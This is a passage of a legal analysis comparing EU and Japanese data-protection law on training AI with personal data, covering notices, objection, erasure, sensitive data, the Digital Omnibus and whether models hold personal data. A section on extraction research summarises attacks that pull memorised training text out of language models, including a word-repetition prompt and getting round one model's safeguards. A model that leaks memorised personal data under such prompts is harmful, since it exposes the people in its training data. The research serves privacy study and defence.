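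This version would probably pass. The EDPB says that the balancing test "may generally be considered as met" in a similar case, where the developer uses only freely accessible text that people have clearly made public themselves, respects copyright objections, limits memorisation and names its sources. The CNIL reaches a similar conclusion about a social network that trains a search assistant on its own users' public posts and links to the opt-out from its homepage.

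A difficulty remains because forum users often write about other people. If a customer complains that a named electrician left dangerous wiring, the electrician didn't make the post public and may never see the notice. Replacing names before training protects people like the electrician better than an opt-out could.

If the forum's operator trained the chatbot itself, it would have to check whether the new use is compatible with what it originally told its members. It could hardly claim that informing them individually was too difficult, because it could email them.

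Under Japan's exemption, the outside company could collect all the public posts without consent, including those with sensitive data. It would have to publish a notice, but it would not have to consider what the writers expected, offer them an opt-out or wait before training.

### The duty to inform

When a company obtains personal data from somewhere other than the person concerned, Article 14 of the GDPR requires the company to tell that person within a month at the latest. The notice must cover the company's identity, the purpose and legal ground for using the data, the recipients, the types of data and the person's rights. It should normally also name the source.

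Under Article 14(5)(b), the company need not inform people individually if this is impossible or would take disproportionate effort. It must instead publish the information, typically on its website, and protect people's rights in other ways. To decide whether the effort is disproportionate, the company weighs it against how people would be affected by not being told. According to the EDPB, relevant factors include the number of people, the age of the data and the safeguards, and the company can make this assessment for the dataset as a whole.

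Two of the EDPB's examples show roughly when a developer can rely on a public notice instead of contacting people individually. A public notice is enough when the developer collects a very large volume of posts, going back twenty years, from pages without direct identifiers. But the developer has to contact each person when it takes two years of discussions from a closed group of 5,000 people whose full names and email addresses appear in the data.

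The CNIL adds in *Informing data subjects* (2026) that a large volume of data does not alone prove that informing people individually would take disproportionate effort. But it accepts that a public notice is usually enough for a language model trained on many websites, if the data pose no risk to the people concerned and those people cannot be unaware that the data are public. Searching for the contact details of pseudonymous writers would also mean collecting more information about them.

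The regulators differ on how much a public notice must disclose about data sources. If a developer has used many sources, the CNIL generally accepts categories of website or the names of a few main sources. The EDPB's draft requires the list of sources to be as complete as possible, with reasons for any omissions. French developers may have to publish more if the EDPB keeps this wording in the final version.

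### Objection and erasure

When a company relies on legitimate interest, Article 21 gives people a right to object on grounds that relate to their particular situation. Someone hiding from a violent former partner, for example, could object to a developer's use of posts that mention their new town. To keep using the data, the company must show either that it has compelling grounds that override the person's interests or that it needs the data for legal claims.

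When a person makes a request about their data, a developer may be unable to find them in its training set, especially after removing names. The GDPR does not require the developer to collect more identifying data just to answer the request. The person can supply the missing information, such as a username or the address of a web page.

Article 17 gives people a right to erasure in several situations, including after a successful objection. Deleting a post from a training set is similar to deleting a record from any large database. Removing its contribution from a trained model is harder, because training spreads that contribution across many parameters. The CNIL's *Ensuring and facilitating the exercise of data subjects’ rights* (2026) describes methods for tracing and removing individual contributions, known as machine unlearning, as still under research.

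If the model still contains personal data, the CNIL regards retraining on a corrected dataset as the most effective remedy. A developer may collect several requests and retrain periodically, but it normally has to answer each request within a month, or three months in complex cases. It may therefore need to filter the model's output in the meantime. Filters leave the data in the model, and a filter built from a list of people who objected can help an attacker work out who was in the training data. For this reason, the CNIL prefers general filters that catch personal data of any kind.

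The CNIL thinks the developer of a large language model may in principle refuse a request from a public figure if the model gives accurate information about their public functions, because retraining would cost so much. But it thinks the developer of a model for insurers must in principle find a solution if the model reveals the settlement of a private individual's claim. As unlearning methods improve, developers may have to grant requests they can refuse today.

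*Regulating the Irreversible* (2026), a post on the law firm blog Privacy World, argues that the EDPB admits that models cannot easily unlearn data but does not always adjust its requirements accordingly. The CNIL's proportionality approach partly addresses this criticism, but it disadvantages people who request erasure, because their chances of success depend partly on how expensive the model was to train. An opt-out before training avoids this problem if people hear about it in time.

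### What people in Japan get instead

| | GDPR, with legitimate interest | Japan's statistics exemption |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | Individual notice, or a public one if individual notice is impossible or disproportionate | Public notice only |
| Objection | Yes, on personal grounds, unless the company has compelling reasons to continue | No general right to refuse |
| Erasure | Yes, on the grounds in Article 17, though hard to carry out in a trained model | Requests under Article 35 of the APPI, which also need a specific ground |
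| New uses of the data | Allowed if compatible with the original purpose, or with a new legal ground | The company may use the data only for the published analysis, and a recipient generally cannot pass them on |

For scraped data, the two systems differ less in practice than they appear to in the table. In both, people who think to look for a notice will usually find one on a website. The European notice must explain the right to object, but people can use that right only once they know about the company.

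The difference is larger when an organisation shares records it already holds. A European shop that gives purchase histories to a developer can notify its customers by email beforehand, and a customer who objects has a realistic chance of being left out. In Japan, the only notice may be a web page that names the two companies, and a customer who read it in time would not gain a right to refuse.

Japanese law is stricter about what happens after data is shared, because the developer cannot argue, as it could under the GDPR, that a new purpose is close enough to the old one. This restriction protects everyone in the dataset, including people who never read notices, but it depends on the PPC discovering breaches. An objection under the GDPR can succeed even when the developer has followed every rule.

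### The GDPR's own rules on statistics

The GDPR also has provisions on statistics that superficially resemble Japan's exemption. Article 5(1)(b) bars companies from reusing data in ways incompatible with the original purpose, but further processing for statistical purposes does not count as incompatible. Article 89 requires safeguards for such processing, including the use of data that no longer identify people if that is enough for the company's statistics.

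A supermarket that collected purchase records to deliver orders can therefore use them to compile demand statistics without having to show that this fits the original purpose. It still needs a legal ground under Article 6, but Recital 50 suggests that it can continue to rely on the ground that justified the original collection. An outside developer that receives the records needs its own ground, usually legitimate interest with the full balancing test. Japan's exemption covers both the new purpose and the transfer to an outside developer.

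Recital 162 describes the result of statistical processing as aggregate data rather than personal data. It adds that nobody may use the result, or the underlying personal data, to support measures or decisions about a particular person. Read literally, this would exclude a model that ranks job applicants, and probably one that estimates a patient's stroke risk. Japan's definition has no such wording. A recital only helps to interpret the law, but this one makes it hard to treat much commercial AI as statistics under the GDPR.

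People have fewer rights when processing qualifies as statistical. Article 14 waives the duty to inform people when doing so would take disproportionate effort, and it mentions statistical purposes as a typical case. The EDPB warns companies with other purposes against relying on that exception routinely. Article 89 also lets the EU or its member states restrict some rights, including the right to object. According to the CNIL, France lets organizations refuse requests that would make the statistical work impossible or seriously impede it.

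### The Digital Omnibus

The case-by-case test leaves developers uncertain until a regulator or court has examined their project. The CNIL notes in *The legal basis of legitimate interest* (2026) that it has called for a specific legal framework for scraping. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a broader change as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital laws.

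The package has separate parts on AI and on data. The AI part, in force since July 2026, mainly postpones deadlines in the AI Act, the EU's law on AI systems (Cornelißen 2026, *Daten-Omnibus*). The data part would amend the GDPR and is still a proposal.

In the data part, the Commission proposed a new Article 88c, which would expressly allow companies to rely on legitimate interest for developing and operating AI, unless people's interests override theirs. Companies would have to apply safeguards, including greater transparency and an unconditional right to object. The clause would change the assessment of the interest very little, since the EDPB already accepts AI development as a possible legitimate interest. It would strengthen the right to object, because people would no longer have to give reasons.

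In a joint opinion of 10 February 2026, the EDPB and the European Data Protection Supervisor, who oversees the EU's own institutions, called the new clause unnecessary. According to *Unpacking the EU Digital Simplification Omnibus*, a set of conference slides, both bodies wanted more transparency and clarity on the balancing test and the right to object if legislators kept the clause.

*The Digital Omnibus*, a statement by the digital rights network EDRi, warns that the clause could create a presumption that large-scale reuse of data is acceptable. *Digital Omnibus AI is nearing the finish line*, by the German law firm Noerr, welcomes the clause as a way to reduce legal uncertainty and dependence on consent. The Commission's wording keeps the balancing test, so it does not give blanket permission. But if the legislature had just named AI development as something legitimate interest can support,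 a regulator would find it harder to conclude that a whole type of AI training fails the test.

The member states at first agreed with the sceptics and opposed Article 88c in a compromise text of 15 April 2026, according to Agence Europe's *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI*. A text of 21 May also left the clause out, according to Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026). Noerr criticised the plan to mention legitimate interest only in a recital.

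By October the member states had changed course. On 21 October they agreed their negotiating position, and the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced it the same day. Cornelißen reports that the position contains a new Article 88 bis, which would allow AI systems and models to be developed and operated on the basis of legitimate interest. The privacy group noyb responded in *AI: EU Member States approve "digital expropriation" of Europeans for AI companies*, accusing the governments of creating massive loopholes for AI.

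The European Parliament has not yet settled its own position. Its members have tabled more than 1,000 amendments to the GDPR changes, according to *Data Privacy Ranking* by the campaign site GDPR-OMNIBUS. The political camps were still far apart in early October, according to Ströbele Romero's *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co* (2026). Cornelißen expects the Parliament's position in February 2027. The Parliament, the Council and the Commission must then agree on a common text.

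## Sensitive data: health, beliefs and criminal records in training sets

Both laws give extra protection to information that could expose someone to discrimination, such as an illness, a religion or a criminal record. For AI developers, the two laws differ most in how they treat this information. A company that passes the GDPR's legitimate-interest test still cannot train on health data unless a separate exception applies. Japan's statistics exemption, by contrast, covers sensitive data on almost the same terms as other data.

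### The two lists

| Type of information | APPI, Article 2(3) | GDPR |
|---|---|---|
| Race or ethnic origin | Race | Both |
| Religious, philosophical and political beliefs | Yes, as "creed" | Yes |
| Health | Medical history, disabilities, check-up results and treatment | All data concerning health |
| Criminal record | Yes, including arrests and prosecutions | Outside Article 9, but restricted by Article 10 |
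| Having been the victim of a crime | Yes | No |
| Social status | Yes | No |
| Trade union membership | No | Yes |
| Sex life and sexual orientation | No | Yes |
| Genetic data | In part, for example as medical test results | Yes |
| Biometric data | No, though the 2026 Act adds separate rules for facial-recognition data | Yes, when used to identify someone |

Social status means a position that people cannot easily leave by their own efforts, such as descent from a historically outcast community. It does not include a job or a university degree.

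The laws also differ on information that merely suggests a sensitive fact. The PPC's general guidelines don't treat such information as sensitive, and give the purchase of a religious book as an example. The EU Court of Justice treats much of it as sensitive. In 2022 the court held that publishing the name of an official's partner can reveal the official's sexual orientation and so falls under Article 9. In 2024 it held that online orders for pharmacy-only medicines are health data even when the customer needs no prescription. A drugstore's purchase records may therefore be ordinary data in Japan but partly sensitive in the EU.

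The Diet was also concerned about this gap. According to Watanabe, both committees pointed to profiling that infers people's beliefs from the advertisements they view and what they buy, and asked the government to keep studying how to regulate it.

### What each law forbids by default

The APPI controls sensitive data mainly when they pass from one party to another. It requires consent at that stage and bars companies from sharing the data under the opt-out scheme. A hospital that lawfully holds a diagnosis needs no further permission to use it within its stated purpose.

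Article 9 of the GDPR prohibits every kind of processing of health data, so it applies when a hospital records a diagnosis, when the hospital copies it into a training set, and when a developer trains a model on it.

Article 20(2) of Japan's APPI already allowed companies to collect sensitive data without consent if it had been published by the person concerned, a public body, an academic institution, the press or certain others. The statistics exemption extends this to information that anyone else has made public, such as a post about a neighbour's illness. It also spares developers from sorting billions of pages by who published them.

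### The exceptions in Article 9

Article 9 has ten exceptions, which do not include legitimate interest. Most concern situations such as employment, medical emergencies or court cases. A developer might use three: explicit consent, data that the person has "manifestly made public", and scientific research or statistics. The developer also needs a legal ground under Article 6, as the Court of Justice confirmed in a 2023 case about health data.

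Explicit consent can work for a hospital that recruits volunteers, but not for data collected from the web. The exception for research and statistics requires an EU or national law that permits the processing and sets safeguards, so a company cannot rely on it just by describing its project as research. The scope of the exception therefore varies by country.

For scraped data, developers usually rely on the exception for data that people have made public themselves, which the Court of Justice reads narrowly. In a 2023 case between Meta and the German competition authority, it held that users of a website or app make data public only if they have clearly chosen, for example through their settings, to show it to an unlimited number of people. Posting to a small closed group does not meet that test. In 2024 the court added that a man who had mentioned his sexual orientation at a public event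 had not allowed Meta to process other data about his orientation by doing so.

The exception rarely covers data about third parties, because the person concerned must have made the data public themselves. If someone posts publicly that a colleague is in rehab, the colleague has not published that information. Scraped text contains many such remarks, in obituaries, family blogs, local gossip and arguments about politicians' health. A crawler cannot reliably tell whether writers are describing themselves or someone else.

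### Incidental collection and the Cologne ruling

If Article 9 applies to every sensitive remark in a training set, almost any large collection of web text breaches it. In May 2025 the Cologne Higher Regional Court avoided this conclusion. The consumer organisation Verbraucherzentrale NRW had asked for an urgent order to stop Meta from training AI on public Facebook and Instagram posts, partly because they contain sensitive data.

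The court accepted that they do. It held that users who reveal such information about themselves in public posts have manifestly made it public. It did not extend that exception to the people they write about, but reasoned that for those people the ban applies only once they ask Meta to remove the information.

The judges borrowed this idea from *GC and Others*, a 2019 Court of Justice ruling on search engines, which index sensitive pages without targeting them. The Court of Justice held that the ban applies to search engines, but only within their responsibilities, powers and capabilities. In practice, this means they must check a link when someone asks for its removal. The Cologne court considered Meta's training comparable because Meta was not trying to extract sensitive information about particular people.

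A good practical argument for this reading is that no filter can find every sensitive remark in billions of pages. Developers in Japan face the same problem. The PPC's summary of consultation responses, *寄せられた意見の概要* (2025), includes one respondent's view that proving a training set free of sensitive data is extremely difficult, and that the rules should assume such data will be present.

But the Cologne reasoning is hard to reconcile with the Court of Justice's 2023 Meta ruling. The court held that the ban applies whether or not the company is trying to obtain sensitive information. It also held that when a company collects sensitive and ordinary data together without separating them, a single sensitive item triggers the ban. Both holdings leave little room for an exception based on the developer's intentions.

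The comparison with search engines is also weak, because a search engine can remove a link quickly, while a developer may be unable to remove a remark from a trained model. The developer also chooses its sources and can filter them before training. A system that depends on removal requests does little for people who do not know anyone has written about them.

A later judgment makes the request-based approach look even weaker. In *Russmedia*, in December 2025, the Court of Justice held that the operator of an online marketplace must identify advertisements containing sensitive data before publishing them, and check that the advertiser is the person concerned or has that person's explicit consent. The judgment shows that the court is willing to require checks in advance, but it does not settle the matter for AI, because publishing an advertisement exposes someone more directly than training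 on it does.

The Cologne court ruled in urgent proceedings without asking the Court of Justice for its view, and other courts need not follow the ruling. A developer that relies on it takes the risk that the Court of Justice will not narrow its earlier wording.

### The Omnibus clause on leftover sensitive data

The Commission's Digital Omnibus would amend the GDPR itself to deal with incidental collection. Sugimoto's (杉本, 2026) slides for a Japanese government working group, *電子プライバシー規制に関するEUデジタル・オムニバス法案の概要と今後の見通し*, list a new exception to Article 9 for developing and operating AI.

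Under the proposal, developers must take measures to avoid collecting sensitive data. If they still find some in their training, testing or validation data, or in the model, they must remove it. If removal would take disproportionate effort, for instance because they would have to rebuild the model, they must instead prevent the data from influencing outputs or reaching anyone else.

Unlike the Cologne approach, the clause would give developers duties from the start, even if nobody complains. It would also be more lenient than the 2023 Meta judgment, because a developer that had filtered carefully would not break the law by missing a remark. Its weak point is the phrase "disproportionate effort", because the more a model costs to rebuild, the more easily its developer can leave sensitive data in it and rely on an output filter.

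The exception covers only residual sensitive data. Under a recital, developers who need sensitive data for their purpose must use one of the existing exceptions, so a company could not rely on the clause to train a diagnostic model on patient records.

### The Diet's dispute over medical records

In Japan, the political argument was mostly about hospitals. It became heated after the government confirmed that the exemption covers named, unpublished medical histories.

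Watanabe reports that members of the Centrist Reform Alliance repeatedly asked that hospitals remove names and addresses first. Digital minister Matsumoto, a former emergency doctor, refused to make this a general duty because so much medical data is unstructured.

The minister did accept that the necessity condition makes it unlawful to share names that are plainly unneeded and easy to remove. For example, a developer tracking pancreatic cancer through a series of images does not need patients' names. The government also plans PPC rules requiring recipients to delete fields they turn out not to need.

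This answer protects patients better than the government's critics sometimes suggest, but it lets the hospital and the developer make the first decision about whether names are too hard to remove, and both save work by concluding that they are. The PPC could reduce this risk by stating in its guidelines what current software can be expected to find.

Medical groups had objected before the government wrote the bill. In the PPC's 2025 summary, which does not attribute individual comments, one respondent contrasted the proposal with the strict rules that doctors follow even when they use records to treat patients. The respondent asked who would confirm that the results no longer correspond to individuals and who would be responsible if they still did, and warned that sharing could damage patients' trust in their doctors. A headline in the magazine FACTA's *「個情法」改悪* (2026) reports that the Japan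 Medical Association called the plan "extremely dangerous".

Other respondents wanted to control who could receive the data. One pointed out that legal duties do not stop a recipient that never intended to obey them, and proposed outside certification of recipients' data management. Another suggested that whoever manages medical data should review each request before releasing it. The Act instead relies mainly on publication, contracts and later enforcement. These measures may deter an established company with a reputation and assets in Japan, but they are less likely to stop a small firm that can close down after misusing the data.

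The upper house committee rejected the opposition amendment that would have excluded sensitive data from the exemption altogether. The committee then approved the bill with votes from the governing parties, the Democratic Party for the People and Team Mirai, according to the Communist Party newspaper Akahata (*個人情報保護法改定案が可決*, 2026).

The amendment would have given patients certainty but closed the exemption to most medical AI. Web scrapers would still have had to work out who published each sensitive remark. The committee could have chosen something in between, such as requiring hospitals to replace names with codes but adding no requirement for public data.

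Instead, the committee put some of the critics' concerns into its resolution. It asked the PPC to make sensitive data a priority for supervision, and the government to revise the guidelines for the medical sector. As Watanabe describes it, legislators kept a safeguard out of the statute and left it to resolutions, rules and guidelines.

### The "reversal" argument and doctors' confidentiality

Japan already has a special law for reusing medical records, the Next Generation Medical Infrastructure Act. Under this law, government-certified companies collect records from hospitals, remove identifying details and supply the resulting data for research and development. Hospitals must notify patients beforehand, and patients can refuse.

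Centrist Reform Alliance members called the new exemption a "reversal" because it makes the general law looser than the special one. The exemption lets any company that meets its conditions receive medical records without certification. Patients do not get the individual notice or the right to refuse that the special law gives them.

The government replied that the two laws have different purposes. The APPI is a general law for all sectors, and the exemption covers only the creation of statistics. According to Watanabe's account of the debate, the government argued that requiring certification would create a barrier to entry and defeat the aim of encouraging data use.

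The reply is partly convincing. Certified companies can supply researchers with processed records of individual patients, whereas a recipient under the exemption may produce only general results and cannot pass the records on. But the critics were worried about the data used for training rather than the results. An uncertified company may hold names and diagnoses for months while it trains a model, and a leak during that time would harm patients no matter how general the model is.

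Separately from the APPI, Japan's Penal Code makes it a crime for doctors to disclose patients' secrets without a legitimate reason. The health ministry told the Diet that the exemption does not automatically count as a legitimate reason. Whether a disclosure is lawful depends on all the circumstances, and compliance with the exemption's conditions counts in the doctor's favour.

A hospital could therefore comply with the APPI and still face a dispute over confidentiality. Cautious hospitals may refuse to share data until the ministry explains what is acceptable, which would limit the exemption's use in the field where the government most wanted it. The upper house committee asked for guidelines that clarify how the exemption relates to doctors' confidentiality and to the ethical rules for medical research.

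### A blog, a news report and a hospital archive

Suppose a woman writes a public blog about her breast cancer under her own name, and a developer scrapes it to train a language model. In the EU, the exception for data she has manifestly made public probably covers her diagnosis. The developer still needs a legitimate interest and must deal with any objection she makes.

In one entry, she writes that her sister carries the same genetic mutation. The sister has published nothing, so the exception does not cover her. Under the Cologne reasoning, the developer may use the entry until the sister asks for its removal. Under the wording of the 2023 Meta judgment, training on the entry is unlawful from the start. The Omnibus clause would protect a developer that had tried to filter out such remarks, but a developer that noticed this one would have to remove it.

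In Japan, the older exception for people who publish their own data already lets the developer collect the woman's diagnosis. It does not cover the sister's mutation, assuming the mutation counts as sensitive medical information. The statistics exemption would cover the mutation because the entry is public, as long as the developer met the other conditions.

If a developer scrapes a newspaper's report that a named accountant was convicted of fraud in 2009, the data falls under Article 10 of the GDPR in the EU, which covers criminal convictions and offences. Only an official authority may control the processing, unless EU or national law authorises it and provides safeguards. Article 10 has no exception for public information, and the newspaper's freedom to report the conviction does not extend to the developer.

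A strict reading of Article 10 makes this report harder to use than the blog. The Omnibus clause would not help, because it creates an exception only to Article 9. The developer's best argument would again be that, under the 2019 search-engine ruling, which also dealt with reports of criminal proceedings, it only has to act when the accountant asks. The objections to the Cologne reasoning apply here too.

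Japanese developers can already collect the report without consent because a newspaper published it. The statistics exemption matters more if the only source is an anonymous post about the accountant's past. People have less reason to trust such a post, but developers will be able to collect it on the same terms as any other public sensitive data.

The third case is a hospital with 80,000 scans and the radiologists' notes, which an AI company wants for a model that detects tumours. None of the data is public, and the company needs the health data for its purpose, so neither the public-data exception nor the Omnibus clause applies in the EU. The company needs patients' explicit consent or a law on research or health data that permits the project.

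The European Health Data Space, an EU regulation on health records, will provide another route to training data when most of its rules on reuse begin to apply in March 2029. A public body can then grant permits for purposes that include training algorithms. A company with a permit will work in a secure environment with data that do not directly identify patients, who can opt out. This system resembles Japan's special medical law more than its statistics exemption. Ochiai (2026) writes in *Japan's 2025–2026 reforms of health data, AI and clinical research* that Japan examined the European model but chose to reform several laws in parallel.

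In Japan, the hospital could give the scans and notes to the company without asking patients, if building such a model counts as statistics creation under the PPC's rules. The hospital would have to delete the name fields attached to the scans. Names inside the notes could stay if the company needs the notes and removing the names is technically difficult. The hospital would also have to meet the exemption's conditions on publication and a written agreement, and consider its doctors' duty of confidentiality.

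A patient who saw the notice could ask the hospital to stop sharing her records, but she would need a ground, such as likely harm to her rights. The PPC secretariat placed this kind of request under Article 35 in its October slides.

The hospital might prefer another exception. The existing public-health exception applies only when consent is difficult to obtain. According to the Tokyo Foundation's slides *次の「有事」にどう備えるか* (2026), this currently means, for example, that the hospital cannot contact the patients, or that finding them would be enormously expensive and there is no time. Ochiai notes that the 2026 Act also allows the exception when there is a "reasonable ground" not to obtain consent. If the hospital runs the study itself, the academic research exception may be safer than the statistics exemption, since it does not depend on whether a tumour detector counts as statistics.

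## Non-identifying output: whether a trained model still contains personal data

A company can rely on Japan's statistics exemption only if its output is not information about individuals. Anyone can check a table of averages for this by reading it, but nobody can check a language model that way, because it is a file of billions of numbers, called parameters. Yet researchers have extracted names, telephone numbers and long passages of training text from such models, and regulators disagree about what this means in law.

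If a trained model contains personal data, the GDPR applies to the model as well as to the training, so a company needs a legal ground to store the model or offer it to customers. The GDPR does not apply to an anonymous model.

### Anonymous, pseudonymous and aggregated data

Under the GDPR, information is anonymous if it does not relate to an identified or identifiable person. The EDPB's draft *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation*, adopted on 7 July 2026, count people as identifiable if someone could distinguish them from others and treat them differently, even without a name, using means that are reasonably likely in practice. Information can relate to a person through its content, purpose or effect.

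Data are pseudonymous if a code has replaced the name but someone can still reverse the change. If a hospital replaces a patient's name with "patient 48213" but keeps the list that matches codes to names, the records remain personal data for the hospital.

Aggregated data describe groups and are usually, but not always, anonymous. Suppose a firm publishes an average salary of 6 million yen for a ten-person team, then publishes an average of 5.8 million after one person leaves. The team's total pay has fallen from 60 million to 52.2 million yen, so the person who left earned 7.8 million.

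Japan's category of anonymised information, which differs from the European idea of anonymous data, covers records that a company has processed so that nobody can identify the people or restore the original data. Each record still describes one person. The statistics exemption excludes such records as an end product, so on paper its output condition is stricter than Japan's own standard for anonymised information.

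Under the EDPB's draft, a dataset is safely anonymous if nobody can isolate one person's record, link it to other data about that person, or infer facts about the person. A dataset that fails any of these three criteria needs further analysis. The board took comments until 30 October, according to Inside Privacy's *EDPB publishes draft guidelines on anonymisation* (2026). The criteria are easier to apply to tables than to models. As the EDPB noted in its 2024 opinion, a model usually has no records to isolate or link, only parameters that represent probabilities, though it may still be possible to infer information from them.

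### What researchers have got out of models

A language model can usually predict the next piece of text from general patterns. But it may memorise text that follows no pattern, such as a telephone number, or text that may appear thousands of times in the training data, such as a famous paragraph. Extraction means recovering memorised text, either by prompting the model or by examining its parameters. It can also happen by accident, when an ordinary user's question produces someone's details.

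In a membership inference attack, the attacker already has a record and tries to work out whether it was in the training set, typically by checking whether the model predicts it unusually well. This can be harmful even if the model never reproduces the record. If a developer trained a model only on the records of an HIV clinic's patients, learning that someone's record was in the training set reveals their diagnosis.

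In *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (2021), Carlini, Tramèr, Wallace and colleagues provided early evidence that training data can be extracted from a language model. They generated 600,000 samples of text from GPT-2, an OpenAI model released in 2019, and selected 1,800 that looked memorised. With OpenAI's help, they confirmed that 604 of these came from the training data. Some contained the names and contact details of private individuals, and the model had memorised some passages that appeared in only one training document.

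In *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (2023), Nasr, Carlini, Hayase and colleagues asked ChatGPT to repeat a single word forever. It eventually stopped and produced other text, some of it copied from its training data. For about $200 in fees, the researchers recovered more than 10,000 passages that they could match to public web data. Of the outputs they checked for personal information, 16.9% contained memorised personal details.

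More recent models also memorise text. In *Extracting books from production language models* (2026), Ahmed, Cooper, Koyejo and colleagues gave four commercial models the opening of a book, repeatedly asked them to continue, and measured how much of the book they reproduced in long, nearly word-for-word blocks. Gemini 2.5 Pro reproduced 76.8% of the first Harry Potter novel, and Grok 3 reproduced 70.3%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reproduced 95.8% after the researchers got around its safeguards, while GPT-4.1 stopped at 4%.

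Membership inference has been less successful against large models. Hayes and colleagues (2025) tested a strong version in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*. They trained more comparison models than most attackers could afford, with up to a billion parameters, on different parts of a web dataset. They then compared the predictions of models trained with and without a given text. The attack scored below 0.7 in realistic settings, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

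None of these studies estimates what share of people could have their details extracted from a typical model. A bestselling novel appears in training data far more often than a private person's address, so the book results probably overstate the risk to most people. The ChatGPT study, however, counted only passages it could match to its comparison data, so its count is a minimum. The evidence supports the narrower conclusion that large models retain some personal data about some people, and that developers cannot easily tell in advance whose.

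### Hamburg's view that models store no personal data

The Hamburg Commissioner for Data Protection and Freedom of Information, one of Germany's regional regulators, argued in *Large Language Models and Personal Data* (2024) that language models do not store personal data. Before training, software divides text into short fragments called tokens, so the name "Mia Müller" becomes "M", "ia", "Mü" and "ller". The model contains only mathematical relationships between tokens, for example that "ller" follows "Mü" more often than "he" does. In the Commissioner's view, this is a fact about the German language, not about anyone called Mia Müller.

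The Commissioner contrasts tokens with data that the EU Court of Justice has treated as personal, such as IP addresses, exam answers and vehicle identification numbers. Unlike a token, each of these points to a particular person or to something that belongs to one. The Commissioner also rejects a comparison with encryption, because there is no key that would restore the whole training set.

This argument would also imply that a photograph depicts no one, because no single pixel does. The test should be whether the parameters together can return a fact about Mia Müller, and the experiments show that they sometimes can. The EDPB reasoned similarly in December 2024, saying that information can relate to a person even when its encoding hides the connection, because software may be able to recover the information.

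The Commissioner's second argument is more persuasive. Under the Court of Justice's case law, a means of identification does not count if it is illegal or takes disproportionate effort. The Commissioner points out that extraction requires expertise, that developers block known attacks, and that an attacker needs the training data to tell memorized data from invented data. A systematic study does need the training data for this, but someone who extracts a telephone number can check it by calling. The ChatGPT attack also needed little more than an odd request and $200.

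Under Hamburg's position, people could not ask a developer to correct or erase anything in the model itself, only in what users enter and what the system produces. A company could also use a model lawfully even if its developer had broken the GDPR in training it. The Commissioner does accept that the GDPR applies to the training and to any personal data in the output.

Not all other German regulators share Hamburg's view. When it opened a consultation on AI models, the federal data protection commissioner, the BfDI (2025), stated that language models can reproduce personal information from their training data word for word. The law firm VISCHER takes a middle position in *Language models with and without personal data*. It considers that a model contains only the few pieces of personal data it memorised because they occurred frequently, and that the prompt works like a key to pseudonymous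 data. Whether anyone is reasonably likely to use that key depends on the application. This position fits the experiments better than Hamburg's does, although the GPT-2 study suggests that models can memorise data without frequent repetition.

### The EDPB's case-by-case test

The EDPB rejected any general answer to whether a trained model contains personal data. It considers that models designed to provide information about people in the training data, such as one that imitates a particular person's voice, are never anonymous. For any other model to count as anonymous, the regulator must be satisfied that the likelihood of extracting personal data directly from the model and the likelihood of obtaining it through queries, intentionally or not, are both insignificant for every person whose data the developer used.

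The regulator must consider every means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use to identify people from the model, taking into account cost, time and available technology. A model that only a company's employees can reach may therefore need less testing to count as anonymous than one that anyone can download. Output filters help prevent people from extracting personal data through queries, but they don't stop someone who has the model's parameters.

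Developers who claim that a model contains no personal data have to document why. The EDPB suggests looking at how they chose and filtered their sources, how they trained the model, and which attacks they tested. It also suggests comparing the amount of training data with the number of parameters, since a model that is large relative to its data can memorise more of it. Passing a test is evidence of resistance only to the attacks in that test. If the documents do not show that the developer's anonymisation measures were effective, the regulator can find that it failed to meet its duty to demonstrate compliance, even if nobody has extracted personal data from the model.

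The standard is demanding, and the EDPB gives no number for "insignificant". A developer that scraped billions of pages does not know whose data it has, so it can hardly show that the risk to each person is insignificant. Large general-purpose language models will probably fail, but a small model trained on coarse, well-filtered data could pass. If a model is anonymous, the EDPB accepts that the GDPR would not apply to running it, even if the original training was unlawful, as long as running it involves no other personal data.

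### Whether the answer depends on who holds the data

In September 2025 the Court of Justice ruled in *EDPS v SRB* that data can be personal for one organisation and not for another. After the Spanish bank Banco Popular collapsed in 2017, the Single Resolution Board (SRB), an EU body that deals with failing banks, asked the bank's former shareholders and creditors for comments on whether they should receive compensation. It replaced the names with codes and sent some of the comments to the consultancy Deloitte. Several people complained that the SRB had not told them it would share comments with Deloitte.

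The Court of Justice of the European Union held that a personal opinion necessarily relates to the person who expressed it, according to its press release on the judgment, *The Court of Justice clarifies the scope of the concept* (2025). It also held that replacing names with codes can, depending on the circumstances, prevent a recipient from identifying anyone, in which case the data are not personal for that recipient. This did not help the SRB, because the duty to tell people about recipients arises when an organisation collects the data, and the SRB could identify the writers at that point.

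Applied to AI, the ruling suggests that a model could contain personal data for its developer but not for a customer. The developer has the parameters and often the training set, while a customer that uses the model through a filtered interface may have no realistic way to extract personal data from it.

The EDPB's anonymisation guidelines limit this argument in two ways. A contractor that processes data for a client must assess anonymity from the client's perspective, so a cloud provider cannot treat a model as anonymous just because its own staff cannot identify anyone. And when an organisation publishes information, it must consider what skilled readers could do with it. The guidelines cite a case about an EU press release, in which the court considered the research skills of investigative journalists. By the same reasoning, a developer that releases a model for download should assume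 that some users will be experts in extracting personal data.

The European Commission wanted to write this relative approach into the GDPR. Under its Digital Omnibus proposal of November 2025, which Sugimoto translates, information would not be personal for an organisation that cannot identify the person by means it is reasonably likely to use, even if a later recipient might be able to. A new Article 41a would have let the Commission set criteria for when pseudonymised data stop being personal for a given organisation.

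The member states removed the new definition in a draft of 20 February 2026, as the privacy professionals' association IAPP reported in *EU member states' leaked Digital Omnibus compromise proposal eliminates revised GDPR definition* (2026). The draft of 21 May mentions the idea only in a recital, which refers to an organisation's "actual technical, organisational and legal capabilities". It also removes the Commission's power and instead requires the EDPB to issue an opinion. Truth on the Market, which supported the original proposal, objects that the EDPB would then define the limits of its own jurisdiction. EDRi (2026) welcomed the earlier draft's deletion of the definition but warned that the recital could still encourage too broad an interpretation.

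The definition would matter most to companies that use other companies' models. They could argue more confidently that hosting a model is outside the GDPR, although they would still be responsible for personal data in its answers.

### The debate in the Diet

A witness told a committee of Japan's Diet that training a foundation model, a large model that developers adapt for many uses, is not a process of anonymisation. The witness argued that a model trained on personal data isn't automatically non-personal, and that the risks of reconstruction and membership inference remain.

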